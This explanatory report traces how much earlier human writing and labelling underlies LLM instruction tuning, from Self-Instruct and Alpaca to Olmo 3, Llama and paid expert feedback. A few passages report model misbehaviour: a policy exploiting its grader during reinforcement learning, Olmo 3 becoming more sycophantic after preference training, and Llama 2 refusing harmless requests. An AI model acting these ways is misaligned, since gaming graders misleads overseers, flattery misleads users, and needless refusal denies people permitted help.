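1. A program picks eight instructions, normally six that people wrote and two that GPT-3 wrote earlier. GPT-3 reads them and adds new ones.
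2. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, using 31 of the seed instructions as examples.
3. GPT-3 writes an input, if the task needs one, and an answer. For classification tasks it writes the answer first. Otherwise its inputs tend to be all of one kind, such as correct sentences for a task about spotting grammatical errors.
4. A filter removes broken examples, instructions about images or graphs, and instructions that overlap too much with existing ones. The remaining tasks join the pool, and the loop starts again.

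The loop produced 52,445 instructions, about 300 for each seed. In one example, a pet writes to its owner that the food is great but that the owner pushes it away when it tries to cuddle. Many others were worse. One of the researchers checked a sample of 200 and found that 58% had an acceptable answer and 54% had no errors in the instruction, input or answer.

Wang and colleagues then tuned GPT-3 on this data and tested it on 252 new tasks. Its share of acceptable responses was only five percentage points below that of text-davinci-001, a version of InstructGPT that OpenAI had tuned on human demonstrations. One weakness is that the researchers who wrote the tasks also rated the responses. But the training data was generated without any model tuned on human labels, so the result can't come indirectly from OpenAI's labelling.

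Adding generated examples to the 175 seeds also improved performance, which rose until the dataset reached about 16,000 instructions and then nearly levelled off.

Wang and colleagues also had text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model, rewrite all the answers. GPT-3 did 10% better when tuned on the new answers. This is a rough estimate of how much borrowing from a human-tuned model helps, although text-davinci-003 may have written better answers for other reasons too. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's newer models also used more data, such as code.

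### The people behind one Alpaca example

Alpaca, the dataset that many later studies filtered and shortened, came from the same 175 seeds. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, simplified the loop and replaced GPT-3 with text-davinci-003. Alpaca is therefore a case of distillation, in which one model trains on another's responses. The 52,000 examples cost less than $500 to generate, and tuning LLaMA 7B on them cost less than $100. In a blind comparison by five student authors, the tuned model won 90 times against text-davinci-003 and lost 89.

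If text-davinci-003 had written the pet's letter for Alpaca, the Stanford researchers would have written none of it. The style of the request would have come partly from the seed tasks in the prompt, which people in Washington had written. The model's tendency to answer requests, and to do so briefly and politely, came at least partly from the work of OpenAI's contractors. The lonely pet's complaints would have come from stories and letters by people who had never heard of these projects.

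| Where the count starts | What people contributed | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The Alpaca project | software and test judgements | no new training examples |
| The seed tasks | instructions with answers | 175 |
| OpenAI's post-training | demonstrations and rankings | for InstructGPT, about 13,000 and 33,000 |
| GPT-3's pretraining | web pages and books | hundreds of billions of tokens |

The figures for post-training are only a guide, because text-davinci-003 came later than the InstructGPT models in OpenAI's paper and probably used different data.

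These counts are all correct, but they measure different things. InstructGPT took about 20,000 hours of human feedback. Attributing all of those hours to Alpaca would add 23 minutes of human work to each of its 52,000 examples. Dividing them among a thousand datasets of the same size would add less than a second and a half per example. The total labour is the same in both cases, so the amount per example depends mostly on how often other people reuse the model.

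The same applies to Zhao and colleagues' finding that Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses could match LIMA's hand-picked set. The researchers who selected those responses wrote none of them, but the model that generated them had already learned from contractors' work.

### Answers written for other readers

LIMA used earlier human work more directly. Stack Exchange users wrote 400 of its answers, each with a score (votes for minus votes against) of at least 10. Readers had therefore cast at least 4,000 votes for these answers, four times the number of examples in the whole dataset. The votes were free and served much the same purpose as comparison labels, since Zhou and colleagues could see from them which answers people liked.

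Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, made training examples from web pages that don't answer any particular request. They tuned a model on a small set of examples, then had it write an instruction that each page could plausibly answer. The model selected the best pairs, and the researchers used them to train a stronger model. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, the model produced after two rounds beat every other LLaMA-based model that hadn't learned from a stronger model's outputs. The responses were still written by people, who didn't know their writing would be used as demonstrations.

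Pretraining exposes a base model to text like this before anybody selects examples for tuning. Researchers can study what the model learns from particular kinds of writing only if the developer publishes the training data, as the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) does for its Olmo models. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes a 2026 study by Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty, who estimated how much 5.68 million training documents had influenced Olmo 3's answers on four benchmarks. The model relied unusually heavily on literature, customer support pages and question-and-answer threads for questions about people's feelings and intentions, and more on technical and scientific writing for the other three benchmarks.

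Matlin and Chakraborty then made the model "unlearn" the most influential documents from the literature category. Its score on the social questions fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. This is evidence that particular human writing supports particular abilities. The study didn't measure instruction following, though a model could learn from customer support pages and question threads that requests get answers.

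### Instruction data in base models

Forum posts are in the pretraining data because they are on the web. Since about the end of 2023, developers have also deliberately added instruction data to it, which makes experiments on "base" models harder to interpret.

Hewitt and colleagues, who trained models on responses alone, checked whether hidden instruction data could explain their results. They had no guarantee that Meta had kept such data out of Llama 2, so they repeated their experiments on the February 2024 version of OLMo-7B, a weaker model whose developers had publicly ruled out any deliberate use of it. The two models gave similar results, so hidden instruction tuning probably doesn't explain them. Olmo 1.7, a later version, would not have been suitable for this check because Ai2 included instruction data in it. The check also couldn't rule out the influence of ordinary questions and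 answers on the web, which nobody had removed from the training data.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured the effect of this kind of practice by testing 56 base models and comparing those trained before November 2023 with those trained after. They chose that date because developers began to report around then that they included instruction data in pretraining, or chose pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores. For the same amount of computation, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU's academic questions and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

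The researchers then tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones much less, which shrank the gap on each test to half a point. When the researchers gave the practice material only to a group of older models, those models scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than older models that hadn't received it. These differences were close to the newer models' original lead.

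Much of what the newer models had learned seems to have been the multiple-choice format. On ARC and HellaSwag, two other benchmarks, they had a large lead when the questions listed the possible answers, but no significant lead when the researchers instead scored each answer by the probability the model assigned to it.

*Training on the Test Task* uses a model's release date as a stand-in for practice, because most developers don't publish their training data. The size of the remaining gap may also depend on the practice material. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that tuning the same base model on different datasets can give substantially different scores on reasoning tasks. MMLU's practice questions are mostly about reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge.

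Still, the models' release dates help show which results on small datasets are more open to doubt. GPT-3, LIMA's LLaMA 65B and the Llama 2 models all came out before November 2023, and adding instruction data to pretraining seems to have been less common then. The worry is greater for experiments on newer models, such as those in s1 and LIMO, because if a developer has already put a million examples into pretraining, fine-tuning on a thousand more will look remarkably efficient.

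### Inside Olmo 3's training data

Ai2 has taken this practice far with its Olmo models, adding most of its instruction data in midtraining, a short stage after the main part of pretraining that uses smaller amounts of better text. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 57.3 million documents from FLAN among the sources for OLMo 2's midtraining, so FLAN is part of the base model's training data. FLAN is the collection of language tasks that worked much less well as training data than InstructGPT's 13,000 demonstrations.

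*Olmo 3* (2025) lists all the midtraining data for the next generation of models, about 100 billion tokens. The table shows the parts that most resemble post-training data.

| Material | Tokens | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 5.0 billion | 14.8 million |
| Tülu 3's instruction-tuning data | 1.1 billion | 1.45 million |
| Reddit threads rewritten as quiz questions by GPT-4o mini | 5.9 billion | 101 million |
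| Nine sets of model-written reasoning | 8.3 billion | 3.3 million |

FLAN and the Tülu 3 data alone contain roughly 8,000 times as many tokens as LIMA. Ai2 said the purpose of this data was to prepare the model for post-training.

Human influence begins even earlier, in the choice of web pages. Ai2 trained a small program to score pages for quality. Its examples of good text included questions and answers from Reddit (ELI5) and people's conversations with ChatGPT (WildChat). The program scored a pool of 8 trillion tokens, and Ai2 repeated the best pages up to seven times. A page that resembled a helpful answer was therefore more likely to be included in the training data and to be repeated there.

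The Olmo 3 team ran midtraining with and without the instruction data and the written-out reasoning, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The average score on a set of benchmarks for base models was 50.7 with this material and 48.8 without it. The mathematics score rose most, from 43.1 to 48.7. The test doesn't separate the effect of the instruction data from that of the reasoning, and it doesn't show how many examples the model would need afterwards to become a good assistant.

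This history complicates two results from 2026. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used Olmo 3 models from before midtraining, so their very short programs didn't benefit from the material in the table, but the models had already been trained on web pages chosen because they resembled chat data. Kopiczko and colleagues used 1,600 worked solutions to improve Olmo3-7B's reasoning. If they started from the standard base model, it had already been trained on about 3.3 million documents of written-out reasoning, so the solutions may mostly have brought out an ability it already had.

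### Written principles in place of labels

So far the earlier human work has been text for models to imitate. Judgements of a model's own answers are harder to reuse, as Christiano had argued. Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in December 2022 to get round this problem for one kind of judgement, which of two responses is less harmful.

Anthropic's researchers wrote a short list of principles, such as a preference for the less harmful or less toxic response. A model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against a principle and rewrote them, and the researchers tuned a model on the rewritten answers. That model then produced pairs of responses to further requests, and another model used a principle to choose the better response in each pair. The researchers trained the reward model on these choices in place of human labels on harmlessness.

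The method replaced one category of label and kept the others, so people still did a lot of the work. The model that wrote the first answers had been trained to be helpful through RLHF, and the reward model was still trained on human comparisons of helpfulness. People also wrote many of the harmful requests and the sample criticisms given to the model as examples, and crowd workers compared the finished models.

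For that category, though, principles do save human work. A model can apply a principle to a million pairs as easily as to ten, including pairs from models newer than the principle itself. But people still have to judge whether the model applies the principle as they would.

*Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) combines written principles with Wang and colleagues' loop. A base model invents its own requests, including ones on chosen topics meant to expose its weaknesses, so people need to write fewer.

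### Moved or reused?

Contractors, forum users and the makers of older datasets may simply have done the human work earlier, and the later project left it out of its count. That work may also have become reusable, so that each new project can use it with almost no extra effort or expense. Both can be true of the same dataset. To tell how much each matters, one can remove the earlier work and see what still works, or measure the effort and expense of reusing it.

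Removing earlier instruction labels does surprisingly little harm. GPT-3 came close to text-davinci-001 using data it had written itself, and OLMo-7B learned to follow instructions from responses alone, without any deliberate instruction data in its pretraining. The 10% gain from text-davinci-003's answers suggests that earlier labels help, but a base model can become a passable assistant without them, so earlier labelling does not fully explain how small datasets achieve this.

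None of these studies removed ordinary human writing from the pretraining data. A direct test would be to pretrain two models, one without forums, advice columns and how-to pages, and tune both on LIMA's examples. If the model without those pages needed many more examples, the people who wrote them would deserve much of the credit for LIMA. Such a test has become easier to run. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, announces five small base models with all their training data and code. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on one eight-GPU machine, and pretraining the largest, with 2.7 billion parameters, takes about a week on 16 such machines. The smallest may be too weak to make a good assistant, but the largest is probably good enough for a useful comparison.

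The evidence on cost favours the second reading, because human-written text can be reused. Self-Instruct and Alpaca both used the same 175 seeds, and FLAN, from 2021, was still useful to Olmo 3 four years later. But reuse has legal limits. OpenAI's terms forbade using text-davinci-003's output to develop competing models, which is one reason Taori and colleagues released Alpaca for academic use only. Licence restrictions also meant that Ai2 had to use a different model to make its own versions of two effective datasets that Meta's Llama models had rewritten. That took computation, but hardly any new human writing.

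Reuse also carries over the limits of the original. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca's answers were short because text-davinci-003's were. Wang and colleagues expected their method to help most with tasks common in pretraining text and to be unreliable on unusual ones. For unusual tasks, a developer may have no earlier human work to reuse.

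## What human data do developers still pay for?

Developers have to pay people for new data when they have no earlier human work to reuse, and several have published how much they bought. Between 2023 and 2025, they shifted their effort from demonstrations to comparison labels, then used other models to produce most of both. Spending on human experts still grew, and by 2026 one supplier was taking in more than a billion dollars a year.

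### Why Meta moved from writing to judging

Meta first tuned the chat version of Llama 2 on public instruction data, but much of it lacked variety and quality, according to *Llama 2* (2023). Meta's researchers set aside millions of these examples and had contractors write several thousand better ones, which notably improved the model. They stopped at 27,540 demonstrations, about twice as many as InstructGPT had, and noted that LIMA also found that a small set of good examples can be enough.

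Meta also compared 180 of the human demonstrations with responses from the tuned model and was surprised to find that the model's were often as good. A model that already writes about as well as its annotators can learn little from more of their demonstrations, so Meta put more of its annotation effort into having people compare model responses.

The researchers gave several reasons why comparisons worked better. Even skilled contractors write very differently from one another, and a model that imitates all of them also learns from their worst answers. But a reward model trained on comparisons quickly learns to score bad answers low. Imitation also limits the model to what the best writers can do, whereas people can often recognise a better answer than they could write.

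Meta illustrated this by plotting reward-model scores for successive versions of the model, which showed the worst answers gradually disappearing. That fits the explanation, but more good demonstrations might also have removed some of those answers.

For each comparison, a contractor wrote a prompt, read responses from two versions of the model, chose one and recorded how much better it was. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, so contractors read about 2.8 million responses, between 9 and 21 times as many as InstructGPT's labellers read for reward-model training. The responses averaged 234 tokens, so reading them all once at 250 words a minute would take roughly 30,000 hours, more than the 20,000 hours of human feedback for all of InstructGPT.

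Meta needed so many comparisons partly because they go out of date. As the chat model improved, it wrote answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the reward model's accuracy could fall quickly. Contractors therefore delivered labels every week, and Meta collected new ones for the latest model's answers before each round of tuning. Christiano had predicted this expense in his essay on feedback. Old labels still had some value, though, since Meta also trained on public comparisons of other models' answers and saw no harm.

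Llama 2's reward models were still improving when Meta stopped collecting human preference comparisons. But many of the labels carried little information. The helpfulness reward model matched the contractors' choice 80.7% of the time when contractors rated one response significantly better, and only 54.7% of the time when they saw almost no difference. For Llama 3, Meta discarded comparisons between similar responses.

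Extra labels made a clearer difference to safety. Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and increased the safety data in steps from nothing to about 100,000. Safety scores on risky prompts rose a great deal, while helpfulness scores stayed about the same. Both scores came from Meta's own reward models, so human raters might have found a smaller gain. The extra data also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as one for a recipe called "Christmas Crack".

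### How models took over most of the work

In its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (June 2024), NVIDIA reported using only about 20,000 human-annotated examples for its 340-billion-parameter chat model. Half were for instruction tuning and half were for training a reward model. Models generated over 98% of the data used for tuning.

The 10,000 human-rated examples for the reward model were worth buying, even though models wrote nearly all the other data. People rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the reward model learned to predict the ratings. NVIDIA then used it to rank responses for two much larger preference datasets, of 160,000 and 300,000 examples. On a test with pairs that are hard to tell apart, the reward model picked the better response 87% of the time. A language model asked to judge the same kind of pair was right 54% of the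 time, barely better than guessing.

NVIDIA's total doesn't count all the human work behind its data. An instruction-tuned model from the company Mistral wrote the first round, so NVIDIA indirectly relied on any human work that went into tuning that model. NVIDIA also used real users' prompts and older question-and-answer datasets.

Meta published less about Llama 3 than about Llama 2. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) breaks down the human comparisons by subject (82% general English and 7% coding, for example) but gives no total. Contractors now held whole conversations with the models and compared two responses at each turn. They could also improve the better response by editing it or telling the model what to change, which gave Meta three ranked responses instead of two.

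People wrote few of Llama 3's demonstrations. For each prompt collected from contractors, the latest model usually wrote between 10 and 30 responses, and a reward model picked the best one to train on. Human annotations made up 2.4% of the multilingual instruction data. Meta generated more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples because they cost less than human annotation and didn't depend on annotators' expertise.

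*Tulu 3* (2024) lists the training data in Ai2's open recipe. Of 939,344 instruction-tuning prompts, 9,500 came from No Robots, a dataset written by paid expert annotators, and 7,132 came from OpenAssistant, a dataset written by volunteers. Ai2 generally kept answers that people had written. GPT-4o answered many of the other prompts and turned 33 human-written instructions with checkable constraints into 29,980 new ones. Models also supplied the preference labels. Ai2 counted 354,192 preference pairs, well below the million in Lambert's summary of the recipe.

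Prompts from real users were harder to replace. When Ai2 removed 100,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT from the training data, the instruction-tuned model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 12.4% to 7.5%.

A year later, for the reasoning version of *Olmo 3*, Ai2 kept 6,647 OpenAssistant prompts but replaced the volunteers' answers with responses and reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Other models wrote nearly all of the remaining 2.25 million examples. It would be impractical to have people write thousands of tokens of reasoning for each of a million problems, so the move to reasoning models probably hastened the end of handwritten demonstrations.

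Ai2 also found a way to make preference pairs without anyone judging them. It took one response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and another from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, and assumed the larger model's was better. Training Olmo 3 to prefer the larger model's responses to the smaller model's improved it, even though training it to imitate the larger model's responses made it worse.

This shortcut seems to have increased sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after preference training. Pairs judged by a GPT model led to less sycophantic agreement than pairs made from a strong and a weak model. Human judges might have rewarded some flattery too, but nobody had looked at what the preferred answers in the automatic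 pairs had in common.

| Model | Human demonstrations | Human comparisons or ratings | Model-written data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | 27,540 | 1,418,091 | total undisclosed |
| Nemotron-4 (2024) | about 10,000 | about 10,000 | about 1 million instruction examples; preference sets of 160,000 and 300,000 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | total undisclosed | total undisclosed | over 2.7 million coding examples; other totals undisclosed |
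| Tülu 3 (2024) | at least 16,600, nearly all from older datasets | no new ones listed | most of 939,344 instruction examples; 354,192 preference pairs |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | almost none | none listed | about 2.25 million instruction examples for the reasoning version; at least 135,000 preference pairs for the 7-billion-parameter model |

The table doesn't show a steady fall in human work across the industry. NVIDIA and Ai2 released their models openly and had good reasons to avoid paying for new labels. New human comparisons were still published after these models came out. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, is an open dataset that covers a range of tasks and languages. For the leading closed models, the accounts of companies that sell human data are a better guide than the table.

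### The market for experts

Mercor began in 2023 as a recruiting tool and now supplies people to train and evaluate AI models. In July 2026 the business news site The Information reported on one of Mercor's financial documents. According to a Chinese summary of that report, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that develop foundation models, and its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year.

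Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, or roughly $410 million for those six months. That is eight times the $50 million that Leike and colleagues estimated for annotating every feature film in a large database. Even at $100 an hour, it would buy about four million hours of work, 200 times the hours spent on human feedback for InstructGPT. Mercor is only one of several competing suppliers, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI.

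The people doing this work have changed as well. InstructGPT's contractors had to pass a screening test, but they didn't need professional qualifications. Mercor's contractors include lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers with doctorates, who assess answers in their own fields. A crowd worker can usually tell whether a poem is cheerful, but it usually takes legal training to tell whether a contract exposes a client to a lawsuit.

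Experts can write a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, instead of grading every answer themselves. A doctor's rubric might award ten points to an answer that asks what medicines the patient already takes, and deduct twenty from one that suggests an unsafe dose. A model judge can then apply the rubric to thousands of answers, and developers can use the scores for reinforcement learning. Like the written principles in Constitutional AI, rubrics reduce the need for human labels, but they can be specific to one kind of task or even a single question. As with those principles, the judge may apply a good rubric badly, or the expert may have left something out.

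Another option is to build a simulated piece of software, called an environment, in which a model practises a job. In a simulated accounting system, for example, a program could check whether the model had entered an invoice correctly. People have to design the system, invent realistic tasks and decide what counts as success, but nobody has to grade each attempt. Some researchers expect environments to replace human feedback for certain tasks. Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor bought Deeptune, a company that designs environments, in July 2026.

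Investors expect demand to last. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, reported the company's latest funding round in November. Mercor's chief executive, who has an obvious interest in demand growing, wrote in announcing the round that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable (Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Mercor also wants to depend less on foundation-model companies, its present customers, and told investors that they would provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030.

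### What the spending shows

Mercor's revenue is good evidence that developers find human data worth its price, but weaker evidence that they need it to make good models. A developer that earns $10 billion a year would gain $100 million from a change that raised its revenue by 1%, so it could sensibly pay tens of millions of dollars for labels that made a barely noticeable difference. Competition strengthens this incentive, since customers may choose whichever model is slightly better.

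Developers also spend some of the money on evaluation. Mercor sells both training data and tests of what models can do, and the published revenue figures don't separate them. A developer might train a model for legal work entirely on model-written data and still pay lawyers to check its advice. As Lambert warned, developers may also buy data and never use it.

Comparing two models in the table gives a rough check on how much human labels add. Tülu 3 and Meta's chat model, Llama 3.1 Instruct, started from the same 70-billion-parameter base model. Meta collected human comparisons over six rounds of tuning, while Ai2 relied on existing datasets and data from other models. On Ai2's tests, Tülu 3 averaged 76.2 and Meta's model averaged 74.1.

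Evidently, a model could reach that level without Meta's labels. But Ai2 had chosen Tülu 3's data with many of these tests in mind, and Meta's model was still better at following checkable constraints (88.0% to 83.2%). Much of Tülu 3's data also came from GPT-4o, whose developer, OpenAI, had long used human feedback, so Ai2 may have benefited from OpenAI's labels without paying for them.

*ALMA* (2024) reached a similar result with less outside help. A Llama 3 base model started with a small set of human examples and generated its own data over eleven rounds of training. It came close to Llama 3 Instruct on several tests of general helpfulness, using less than 1% of the usual number of human annotations. That usual number is hard to verify because Meta's paper gives no totals, and the main results relied on an automatic score. Still, Meta may have used most of its labels to gain the last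 few points of quality.

It is harder for a developer to get useful training examples from another model when its own model is already the best. Meta's 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models improved a lot when trained on programming examples from a larger model. Training the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on its own examples did not help and sometimes made it worse.

Meta fixed this by running the code. The model wrote a solution and tests for it, a program reported any errors, and the model revised the solution. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. The errors gave the model information it couldn't have got by rereading its own work. A legal argument or a research plan can't be tested by running it, so experts may be the best source of corrections for a developer at the frontier.

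### A test of how far expert feedback can stretch

If experts are the only reliable judges, how many of their judgements does a model need? *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies tasks that experts can judge well, but where they can't grade every attempt the model makes during reinforcement learning.

The researchers used a strong model in place of human experts and trained a much weaker model on the task. This let them measure what would happen if the expert graded everything, which would have been far too expensive with people.

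In the first task, Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, learned to write short stories of about 1,000 words, with 500 topics for training and 150 for testing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a detailed critique of each story it was given, then scored it from 0 to 100.

In the second, Anthropic's smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 read roughly 360 proposals for alignment research, drawn from two research training programmes, and planned the best first experiment for each. Each plan had to be detailed enough to carry out without further decisions and short enough to finish in about a week. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the plans.

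For each task, Ye and Benton first trained the weak model directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 graded responses. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans. They treated these gains as the maximum and measured every cheaper method by the share of the gain it achieved:

gap recovered = (score with the method − starting score) / (score with full expert grading − starting score)

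The cheaper methods used a grader built from the weak model itself as the reward model. Giving this grader only the expert's instructions recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for research plans. After a few hundred training steps, the model had learned to get high grades in ways the expert disliked, and its true score began to fall. The percentages are for the best version before that fall, which the researchers found by checking with the expert.

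The researchers corrected the grader in repeated rounds. In each round, the model trained against the grader for a while, the expert critiqued some of the model's latest responses, and the researchers used the critiques to update the grader. They tried two ways of updating it.

The first method changed the grader's prompt but not its weights. The expert model compared its own critiques of ten responses with the grader's, then wrote a rubric to correct the differences, replacing a rubric written by a person. The researchers generated 10 or 20 candidate rubrics and combined the three that agreed best with the expert. The second method tuned the grader to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores.

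| How the grader learned | Stories: gap recovered | Stories: expert samples | Research plans: gap recovered | Research plans: expert samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's instructions only | 8% | used for checking only | 39% | used for checking only |
| Rubrics | up to 35% | about 50 times fewer | about 35% | about 30 times fewer |
| Tuning on fewer critiques | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |
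| Tuning on more critiques | 100% | 3 times fewer | 100% | – |

Rubrics helped with stories, but with research plans they did no better than the plain instructions. In both tasks, revising the first rubric added little. Showing the grader a few complete examples of the expert's grading mostly didn't help, although choosing separate examples for each story topic also recovered about 35%. These results are a reason for some caution about rubrics, at least when a fairly weak model applies them.

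Tuning worked much better. For stories, the smallest version started with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 at each update, while the largest started with 20,000 and added 10,000. Training was sometimes unstable with the smaller amounts, which explains part of the gap between 80% and 100%.

The expert's written critiques mattered more than the scores. When the researchers trained a grader only on scores, the model learned to exploit it within 200 steps after every update. A grader trained only on critiques did as well as one trained on both. A critique can explain whether the problem was the plot or the prose, which isn't clear from a score of 62. The grader therefore learns more from each critique, though a person would need longer to write one.

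The critiques also had to be recent. Ye and Benton restarted story training from scratch with graders from different stages of the loop. Graders that had learned from the second or third round of critiques recovered the whole gap, but one trained only on the original model's stories did not. This supports Christiano's argument that feedback on one model's answers isn't fully adequate for training a better model. One of his remedies, asking for feedback only where it would be most informative, did not help here. Samples chosen because the grader was uncertain or disagreed with the expert were no more useful for rubrics and example prompts than random ones.

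### What this would cost with real people

The rubric method used about 3,000 expert samples for stories, a fiftieth of what full grading used, so full grading must have taken about 150,000. If a human editor spent 15 minutes on each critique, 150,000 critiques would take 37,500 hours. The smallest tuning method would need about 7,500 critiques, or 1,900 hours, which is around a year's work for one person and easily affordable for a company.

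Research plans would be harder. Even a tenth of about 100,000 is 10,000 plans. A specialist who spent half an hour on each would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, to teach one model a narrow skill. Few people in the field can judge such plans well, and most of them have their own research to do.

These figures could be better or worse with real experts. Claude Opus's scores for the same story typically varied by 4 or 5 points, but several people with different tastes would probably disagree more. Haiku and Opus also come from the same company, so Opus's judgements may have been unusually easy for a grader based on Haiku to learn. The researchers tested only two tasks and ran each method once or twice. Since Opus's judgements determined what counted as a good plan, the experiment can't show whether a better-scoring plan would have led to better research.

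Checking also took much of the expert's time. With rubrics, most of the samples went to choosing between graders and detecting when the model had begun to exploit one. The researchers used only ten critiques to write each rubric, but 800 to 960 more to compare the candidates and another 100 at each check during training. On tasks like these, a developer may need an expert more often to detect that training has gone wrong than to explain what a good answer looks like.
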